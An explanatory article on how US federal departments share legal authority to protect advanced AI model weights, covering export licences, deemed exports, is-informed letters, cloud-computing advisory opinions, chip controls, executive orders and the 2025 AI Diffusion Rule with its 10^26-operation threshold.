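# How the US Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense Departments Divide the Protection of Advanced AI Models

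## What Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense can each control

Three US departments share the job of keeping the country's most capable AI models from foreign adversaries. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need permission to leave the country. The Department of Homeland Security polices the border and helps civilian agencies and private industry defend their computer systems. The Department of Defense, which executive documents since September 2025 also call the Department of War, buys AI, reviews Commerce's export licences and contains the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. No single statute covers the protection of AI models. The departments rely mostly on powers that Congress granted with other things in mind, such as machine tools and power grids.

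A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers without asking permission. Most customers have only remote access, which means they send requests over a network and get answers back while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

A model's capability can therefore reach an adversary in four ways. The owner can send the weights abroad. A thief can copy them. A user can use the model remotely. Or the adversary can train a rival model on American chips that it buys or rents.

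| Route | Who has a legal tool | What the tool is |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sends the weights | Commerce | Export licences, which now rest on end-use rules and letters to single companies, since no list entry names model weights |
| Someone steals the weights | Nobody, for private companies in general | Defense can write security terms into its own contracts; Homeland Security can advise |
| Someone uses the model remotely | Commerce, on a disputed reading of the law | A letter requiring one company to get a licence |
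| Someone trains a rival on exported or rented chips | Commerce, with Homeland Security at the border | Chip licences and, since November 2026, licences for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries |

The routes can combine. Distillation, for example, requires both remote access and chips, because a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers.

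### How an export licence works

Commerce's permanent authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which exporters work through in a fixed order.

BIS can require a licence only for items that are "subject to the EAR", its phrase for everything over which it has regulatory authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the licence requirement that Commerce imposed in June 2026 on two models from the AI company Anthropic, points out that the regulations exclude software that its maker has already disseminated widely. Model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download would ordinarily be excluded too.

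The exporter then classifies the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called the Export Control Classification Number. The code and the destination determine whether the export needs a licence. An exporter who is unsure can ask, and BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets a 14-day deadline for the answer. Only a relatively small percentage of exports under the regulations require an application, so most exporters can stop here.

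Items that no list entry covers can still need a licence because of who will receive them or how they will be used. BIS calls these rules catch-all controls. According to *EAR Part 744*, a BIS training presentation, they apply when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or user, or when BIS has informed the exporter of one. The catch-all rules provide most of the control over AI models, since the list entry that BIS created for model weights in January 2025 no longer exists.

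If a licence is necessary, the company applies to BIS, which then has nine days to approve the application, return it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS not to send it certain kinds. A department that wants a refusal has to cite a basis in both statute and regulation. If a department doesn't send a properly reasoned recommendation within 30 days, it counts as having no objection.

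When the departments disagree, the case climbs.

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 | – |
| Recommendations | State, Defense, Energy | 30 | – |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, alone | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
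| President | The President | – | – |

These limits add up to 90 days, the regulation's maximum for resolving an application or referring it to the President. Cases can take longer because the 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant, checking on the foreign recipient or seeking assurances from a foreign government.

Appeals also require more senior officials as they advance. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal beyond it. Defense can therefore delay an export it opposes and force senior officials to review it, but it can lose the vote. The Secretary of Defense must then decide whether the export is important enough to appeal to the President in writing.

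The applicant sees little of this process. According to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, a company may present its case in person at an open session of the committee. It later learns the result but not the reasons. A former committee chair conceded in an article for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that the closed process does nothing to help companies decide which deals to pursue, even when the parties or end uses are the same as before.

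### A foreign engineer at an American company

A company can export technology or source code without sending it abroad. *Export*, the section of BIS's regulations that defines the term, treats releasing either one to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is usually called a deemed export.

An American AI company might employ an engineer in San Francisco who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa. Her manager wants her to find out why a new model keeps failing at a task, which requires opening the weights and reading the training code. Before giving her access, the company must determine whether she is legally a foreign person. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, so a green card would settle the question, but she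 does not have one.

Next, the company asks whether the login would release anything. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, counts reading plans, talking about the technology and hands-on training as forms of release. Reading the source code clearly qualifies. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats direct access to the weights as probably a release of technology. Object code, the compiled version of a program that a computer executes, does not count. Fundamental research is also exempt, but that exemption covers results that scientists ordinarily publish, not a company's secret weights.

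The destination is China. Had she become a permanent resident of Canada after leaving China, it would be Canada.

The remaining question is whether this technology needs a licence for that country, and the answer has changed. The January 2025 control required a licence to export the most advanced weights to any country, but it had a large exemption for deemed exports. Permanent, regular employees of companies with headquarters in a group of approved countries needed no licence, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the control and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The company in the example would now need a licence for the weights only if it knew of a forbidden end use or had received a letter. Such letters can cover a company's own employees. The June 2026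 letter to Anthropic covered its foreign staff until Commerce exempted them two weeks later for one of the two models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

If the engineer had only typed questions into the finished product, she would have seen its answers but not the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that treating a chat session as a release is a considerable stretch. Commerce took that broader view in June 2026. The disagreement matters a great deal because nearly everyone who uses a leading American model does so by typing questions into the finished product.

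### Letters to a single company

BIS normally changes its rules by publishing the changes, but it can also write to a single company to say that certain exports now need a licence. This is called an is-informed letter, and its legal basis is spread across the catch-all rules. Under the rule on military-intelligence end uses, for example, BIS can inform an exporter "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR. It can do so only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve the military intelligence services of China, Russia or another country on a short list. BIS then reviews any application with a presumption of denial, which means the applicant has to persuade it to approve the export.

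Such a notice requires few formalities. In a parallel rule about certain cameras, BIS (2022) allows only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration to give the notice or direct someone else to give it. The notice can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters work well for this purpose because BIS can act in a day, without alerting the customer or waiting for public comment, and the exporter knows exactly which sale to stop.

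The letters also bypass the review in which Defense has a say. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments may still review an application the company files afterwards, but the requirement is already in force by then. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone.

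Some Republicans share the worry about process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), which cleared committee by 43 votes to 1, would require every licence arising from such a letter to go through the ordinary interagency process. A letter would lapse 60 days after Commerce issued a licence under it, unless Commerce had published the letter or turned it into a regulation. Under the bill, BIS could still send such a letter without asking Defense.

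### Defense as reviewer, customer and parent of the NSA

Defense takes part in licensing mainly through the Defense Technology Security Administration, its office for technology transfers. The department deals mostly with encryption and with items that BIS controls for national security or regional stability, including advanced AI chips. The same office sits with Commerce, State, Energy and sometimes Treasury on the End-User Review Committee, which decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List, BIS's public list of parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

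Defense keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese Military Companies, but a company's place on it does not by itself stop Commerce from granting a licence to export to that company. Alibaba and Tencent are both on the list, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still approved exports of AI chips to them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Those chips were among more than 879,000 that BIS cleared for China, out of 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

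As a customer, Defense has more freedom to act. It can make security measures a condition of a contract, inspect whether the supplier complies, and switch to another supplier. It can also warn others against using a supplier, as it did in February 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But a contract binds only a company that agrees to it, so a developer that earns its revenue from consumers and businesses can decline the terms and continue operating as before.

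The NSA's director has binding authority over the government's own national-security systems but not over a private AI laboratory's network. The agency can share with the laboratory what it knows about how foreign intelligence services break in, and it publishes some of this knowledge. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center led the writing of *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others. CISA lists the guidance in *Artificial Intelligence*, its catalogue of official advice.

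### Homeland Security's advice and orders

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within Homeland Security in 2018, co-published that guidance. CISA coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health. Private companies own much of this infrastructure.

Presidential directives divide this infrastructure into 16 sectors and give each one a Sector Risk Management Agency, a federal department that helps the sector's companies manage their risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Treasury is the agency for financial services, the Department of Energy for electricity, oil and gas, Defense for companies that make and maintain military equipment, and Homeland Security for information technology, which includes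 software developers and service providers. AI has no sector of its own, and officials and industry have argued over whether it should. An AI developer fits most naturally under information technology. The electricity for its data centres falls under Energy's sector, and if it sells to the military, it also has dealings with Defense's.

None of these departments commands its sector. Cooperation is voluntary, and the owner of a facility is ultimately responsible for protecting it. Cooperation became harder in March 2025, when Homeland Security ended the legal arrangement that had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence. According to reports in early 2026, a replacement was being prepared. Confidentiality matters a good deal to AI developers, who would not want a frank account of how someone might steal their weights to enter the public record.

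CISA does have some compulsory powers, and they are narrow:

- It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, usually ordering them to fix a particular flaw in their computers.
- It can subpoena internet service providers for a subscriber's identity when it has found a vulnerable critical system online and needs to warn the owner.
- Under a 2022 law on the reporting of cyber incidents, it is the agency that carries out the reporting scheme for critical infrastructure. A report of this kind comes after the break-in.

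CISA cannot order a private AI company to patch a server, move its weights to an isolated network or screen its employees. It also cannot forbid the company from releasing a model or serving a customer. It could issue a binding directive requiring a civilian agency to stop using an insecure AI product, which would put commercial pressure on the developer but impose no legal duty on it.

Congress has given CISA stronger powers before. Until July 2023, CISA ran a programme of compulsory security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might exploit. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a senator blocked the bill and the programme lapsed. CISA's inspectors continued to offer the plants voluntary help. The programme could serve as a precedent for enforceable security rules at AI laboratories, though its lapse shows that such rules can end even when the House overwhelmingly supports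 them.

Homeland Security has firmer powers at the border. Customs and Border Protection can inspect outgoing cargo and seize goods that lack a licence, and Homeland Security Investigations pursues smuggling networks, alongside BIS's own agents and the FBI. These powers suit chips, which travel as cargo with paperwork. They are much less useful for stopping a copy of a model's weights, which can leave the country over an ordinary internet connection.

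### Lawful holders and thieves

Export controls work on companies that hold a model lawfully, which apply for licences because they fear fines, prosecution and the loss of their export privileges. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a company's network will not apply for a licence, so the only protection against it is a security requirement that obliges the company to guard its weights, buildings and staff. Such a requirement does not stop the company from choosing to sell or license its model to the wrong customer.

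Commerce and Defense can work together through export licences, because BIS may attach conditions to them. For satellites going to a foreign launch site, the regulations already require Defense to approve the exporter's plan for controlling the technology and to monitor the launch activities, and the NSA to approve a separate plan for the encryption. Commerce could in principle treat model weights the same way, but the conditions would apply only to companies that need a licence. A developer that keeps its weights in the United States and shows them to no foreign person does not need one, even though its servers may be the ones a foreign intelligence service most wants to enter.

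How much security a company needs depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes five security levels, each meant for a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 is for criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. At level 4, a company should withstand a routine operation by a state with leading cyber capabilities, involving about a hundred skilled people with a year and ten million dollars. Level 5 is for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with around a thousand people, years of preparation and a billion dollars.

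Ordinary corporate security falls far short of that. The RAND team's measures for level 5 include keeping the weights on completely isolated networks, physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them, and building hardware that lets a model answer questions without letting anyone extract its weights. These measures are expensive and slow down researchers, so a company racing its competitors has good commercial reasons to delay them. The team also judged that developers would probably need help from the national-security agencies to reach level 5. The NSA could help a company that asked, and Defense could pay for some of the work through a contract, but neither they nor CISA could force an unwilling developer to start.

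## 2018 to 2024: export law meets cloud computing and AI

Congress anticipated part of this problem when it passed ECRA in August 2018. One section of the act covers "emerging and foundational technologies", which are essential to national security but not yet covered by existing controls. The section gives the executive branch a procedure for identifying these technologies, without naming AI or any other, and requires Commerce to act on the result.

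The procedure, set out in section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the President to run a standing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy and State jointly identify the technologies. Officials draw on public and classified information, including what the government learns when it reviews foreign purchases of American companies. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hold back its development in the United States, and whether they would keep it from spreading. The public must also have a chance to comment.

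Once officials have identified a technology, Commerce must control its export. It can choose how strictly, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. Licence applications go through the same interagency review as those for other exports, so Defense has its usual role. The State Department must also propose that the international groups that coordinate export controls add the technology to their lists. If a group has not done so after three years, the responsible department may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control without it.

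Writing a regulation takes time, so Congress allowed interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". This gave the is-informed letter explicit support in a statute, but only for technologies that officials have already identified through the interagency process. BIS can send letters under its catch-all rules without that step.

Congress also allowed Commerce not to require a licence when an American company sells or licenses a finished item that it generally offers to its customers. An AI developer could argue that a standard subscription fits that description, but Commerce could still require a licence.

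Lawyers expected a lot from the section. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) advised companies that the law effectively required BIS to lead a regular process for adding such technologies to its regulations. Commerce took comments on emerging technologies until January 2019 and asked about foundational ones in August 2020. It then did so little that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised it for failing to carry out the law, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS later used the section for a few narrow items, including software for designing an advanced kind of transistor, but did not use it to control large AI models in these years.

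### Three letters about the cloud

BIS had meanwhile taken a position on remote computing in letters answering companies' questions. The regulations did not directly discuss cloud computing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted, and BIS was the only major export-control agency to have issued formal guidance on it.

The earliest letter dates from January 2009. A company had asked whether it needed export licences to rent out computing power that customers would use over the internet to store data or run programs. BIS answered that the service was not subject to its regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of any data the customer produced, because the customer got the main benefit of sending that data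 abroad.

The letter left several limits in place:

- If the provider sends the customer software or unpublished technical instructions that the regulations cover, that transfer is an export.
- American companies still need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist certain foreign missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons programmes anywhere. This rule applies even when the service involves no export. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.
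- The Treasury Department's sanctions may separately forbid serving some countries or people.

Under an existing rule, exporters could ship certain powerful computers without an individual licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on, but still applied where the provider could identify the machine. So even in 2009, BIS controlled some remote computing by attaching conditions to hardware exports.

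The next letter, in January 2011, concerned foreign network administrators at a cloud provider, who might see controlled technology that customers stored on its servers. BIS reasoned that the provider was not an exporter and therefore could not make a deemed export by letting the administrators monitor or screen customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this has the reasoning backwards, since a company can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense. BIS left open whether the customer would be liable, so the letter gives some reassurance to a company that rents out servers but none to an AI developer that keeps its weights on them.

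In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its reasoning from computing power to finished software. A company had asked about its online store, where customers used applications on its servers without downloading them. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and receives processed data back. Certain foreign governments could therefore use encryption software on a server in the United States without a licence, even if the company would have needed one to send them the software.

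According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), this answered the remaining legal questions for companies selling software over the internet to customers abroad. These companies still had to consider how their products worked. An article in the National Law Review pointed out that some cloud services run faster by loading code into the memory of the user's computer without the user noticing, and that sending this code is an export of software.

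An AI chatbot closely resembles the online store. When a customer in Shanghai types a question, a server in Virginia runs the model and sends back only text. Under the reasoning of 2009 and 2014, the developer has therefore not exported its model.

The text a chatbot produces is harder to classify. BIS added in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context", even without an export of software. If a chatbot's answer contained unpublished instructions for making a controlled machine part, the answer could be controlled technology even if the model itself was never exported. BIS was writing about applications that process a customer's data, years before anyone could buy access to a program that writes detailed technical advice, so lawyers who accept all three letters could still disagree about the chatbot's answer.

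The letters also offer only limited guidance for an industry. In each one, BIS answered a single company's question, and in the 2009 letter it warned that different facts might bring different obligations. The letters showed how BIS interpreted its regulations at the time but did not amend them.

### Hardware first

Commerce acted to keep advanced AI from China by controlling chips. In August 2022 BIS sent letters requiring Nvidia and AMD to get licences before selling their best AI processors there. On October 7 it published a general rule covering such chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced semiconductors.

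The rule covered only powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with a version for the Chinese market, the A800, that had nearly the same computing power as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and set limits on a chip's total performance and on its performance relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, to make it harder to route chips through a third country.

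These controls protected American AI indirectly, by making it more expensive for Chinese developers to train rival models. They did not restrict sending those developers the weights of American models. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could also still rent time on one in an American data centre, because under the 2009 letter the rental was not an export. BIS acknowledged this gap in the 2023 revision and asked for advice on what to do about it. Members of Congress later wrote the Remote Access Security Act to close it.

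### Asking developers how they guard their weights

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 addressed the security of models that stay in the United States, which export law had not covered. It directed Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", defined as large general-purpose models that posed, or could easily be modified to pose, a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such risks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks.

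Companies had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. They also had to describe how they protected the training process and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

BIS collected initial answers through a mandatory survey in January 2024. It then proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The reporting duty would apply to any training run using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and to any cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would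 reach the training-run threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would take about a month.

A company planning such work within the next six months would have to notify BIS at the start of the quarter. BIS would then send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, it would have another 14 days to correct them. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year complying. The government would treat everything they submitted as confidential.

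The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information about industries that national defence depends on. Commerce already held this power and had passed it to BIS, which uses it to survey manufacturers. BIS argued that the armed forces' suppliers would come to rely on these models, so the government had to know whether an adversary could disable, manipulate or steal them. The act also permits the government to inspect a company's premises, but under its proposal BIS would have relied on written questions instead.

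The survey required developers to report, and the proposed rule would have done the same, but the order set no minimum level of security. A developer that kept its weights on a poorly defended server could have complied by describing the server accurately. Still, regular reports would have shown the government how the leading developers protected their weights, and officials could have used that information to offer help or argue for stricter rules.

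President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. BIS never finalized its proposed rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so the new administration ended the reporting duty by choice rather than for lack of legal power.

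Biden had also asked Commerce to study models whose weights anyone can download. The department's telecommunications office, NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and remain able to restrict some future models. These recommendations were advice to the President and required nothing of developers.

### Homeland Security's board and framework

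The same order also made Homeland Security responsible for the risk of AI causing failures in power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The agencies overseeing each sector had to assess these risks every year and report them to the department. Homeland Security then had to incorporate AI risk-management advice from Commerce's standards agency into safety guidelines for the companies that run the infrastructure.

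Biden intended some of this advice to become compulsory. His order gave officials 240 days after the guidelines were complete to take steps towards mandating them through regulation. On the order's timetable, that period ended in late December 2024, about four weeks before Biden left office, and no general mandate followed. A mandate would have applied to companies using AI in infrastructure, so it would have done little for the security of weights at the developers.

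Biden also had the department set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee of experts from companies, universities and government. In November 2024 the department and the board published a framework that assigned responsibilities to cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. According to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), these included responsible design, data governance, secure deployment and continued monitoring.

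The framework was entirely voluntary. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, pointed to industry's intense involvement in writing it but left adoption to companies, as reported in Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. For developers, its main value was in setting out what a cloud provider, a model's maker and a power company might reasonably expect of one another.

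The board worked for barely two more months. On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, saying he wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) reported that the dismissals included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telecommunications networks.

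In March the Department of Homeland Security abolished the AI board through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The framework was never binding, so companies could continue to use it, but the board that had helped write it could no longer revise it.

### The October 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, was Biden's last major division of the work. In it, he treated AI theft as a counterintelligence problem. According to the memorandum, foreign states almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI and had long used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to acquire American technology.

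The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify, with Defense, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and others, the most vulnerable points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for a foreign power to compromise them. The agencies then had to reduce those risks as far as existing law allowed. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to secrets about training or running powerful models.

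For testing, he divided the work by subject and by whether it required classified information.

| Agency | Assignment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through its AI Safety Institute | Act as developers' main contact; seek to test at least two advanced models before release for cyber, biological, chemical and other dangers | 180 days |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | 120 days |
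| Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological dangers | 120 days |
| Homeland Security | Apply the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure through CISA; supply expertise for classified chemical and biological tests | Ongoing |

The arrangement gave a developer one main office to deal with. Commerce's testers did not need security clearances, while the NSA and Energy could use secrets about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that those testers would not ordinarily see. Other agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. If any of them found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend how to reduce the risk.

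The memorandum bound the agencies, but companies could refuse to submit a model for testing, or submit it and release it whatever the testers found. The institute's target of testing two models was expressly subject to developers' cooperation. The memorandum gave none of the agencies the power to make a company protect its weights better.

Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel the memorandum, which formally remained in force for another sixteen months. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where companies could still bring models for testing.

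Trump rescinded the memorandum on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single vendors.

The new memorandum also shifted model protection towards Defense. Its addressees include the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security but not the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had led on testing under Biden. Defense, Energy, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships, which developers can decline, could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet employees and improving data centre security.

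## 2025: Commerce controls model weights, then stops enforcing the control

The October 2024 memorandum left developers to decide how well to protect their weights. On January 13, 2025, Commerce issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most advanced weights out of the country. A company could often avoid the licence by keeping the weights in a data centre that met federal security standards. These were the first American export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

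BIS put the rule into effect immediately, with one week left in Biden's term, but gave companies until May 15 to comply and until January 15, 2026 to meet the main security standards. It did not have to take public comments first because ECRA exempts export rules from that step. Defense, Energy, State and the intelligence agencies had worked on the policy with BIS over the previous year, so Defense had a say in the licence requirement as well as in later applications.

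### Why BIS chose the weights

Developers design a model's architecture, write it in code, and then train it on large amounts of data, which gradually sets the weights. Other people can often find the architecture in published work or reconstruct it, but they need thousands of advanced chips running for months to produce their own weights. BIS therefore concluded that if it controlled both the weights and the chips, an adversary with everything else would still lack a working model.

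BIS also worried that anyone with a model's weights could more easily remove its safeguards, such as the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a chemical weapon. A leak would also be permanent. A terrorist group with a copy could use the model's full abilities indefinitely and pass the file to others in seconds.

BIS's evidence included an April 2024 report in which Homeland Security found that advances in AI might make it easier for both states and private groups to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS also cited a similar assessment by the Director of National Intelligence.

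### The new entry on the control list

BIS created a classification for model weights called 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Because BIS classified weights as technology, showing them to a foreign employee could be a deemed export. BIS avoided most of the resulting paperwork by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in approved countries.

The entry covered the "parameters", meaning every value learned in training, of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. That total included operations used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

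A company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, but BIS treated applications very differently depending on where the recipient had its headquarters. It named 18 foreign partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. It would presume approval for recipients based there and denial for everyone else. (In one passage of its explanation BIS wrote that every application would face a presumption of denial, but the regulation itself applied that presumption only to recipients based outside the listed countries.)

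Most transfers to companies from the listed countries did not need a licence application. Under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, a company based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could receive weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The company had to store them in a facility that met the security standards. An American developer could therefore put its model on its own secure servers in Singapore to give customers there faster service, but it needed a licence to give a copy to a Singaporean company, and BIS would refuse that licence by default.

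BIS did not restrict remote access, so customers could still use even the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. BIS considered this a benefit of its approach because people in countries that could not receive the weights could still use the models. But remote access also made distillation possible.

### Counting to 10²⁶

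BIS used the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its abilities. Developers usually set a computing budget before training, and researchers had found that, for a given architecture, more computation tends to produce a better model. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

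A common way to estimate the operations in a training run is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

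6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

That is just under the threshold. With 45 trillion tokens, the model crosses it:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.5 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁶

Training crosses the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens. Users would probably notice little difference between the two models, but the developer could send the one below the threshold to a bank in Brazil without a licence and should expect a refusal for the other. The developer could stop training early to stay below the threshold, but it would then have to be careful with fine-tuning, because the smaller run leaves room for only 4 × 10²⁴ more operations, about 4 per cent of those already used.

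The estimate applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, training it on 45 trillion tokens would take about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold. It would be less capable than the dense version, but usually much more capable than one would expect from a tenth of the computation.

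This points to a wider weakness in the measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. BIS acknowledged this when it attributed closed models' lead over open ones partly to their developers' secret improvements in method. Distillation can also give a small model some of a larger one's abilities with far fewer operations. After training, a model can often solve harder problems by working on each one for longer, which adds nothing to its training total.

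4E091 also left a gap for specialised models. BIS illustrated the danger with a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts design a weapon. Such a model may need far less computation than a general chatbot. Biden's 2023 order had set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the threshold in 4E091, but BIS did not include it.

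The Bureau of Industry and Security called computation a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. With a computation threshold, a developer could work out before training whether it would need a licence. Testing the finished model would have revealed more about its danger, but the developer would have had to pay for training before learning whether it needed a licence.

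### Published weights

Anyone could still publish the weights of a model of any size for the whole world to download. Published technology already fell generally outside the export regulations, but BIS also defended this as policy. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products such as translation software. BIS decided that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

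BIS also made an allowance for companies that adapt open models, because a modified model kept private would no longer count as published. These companies could add at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training without coming under the control.

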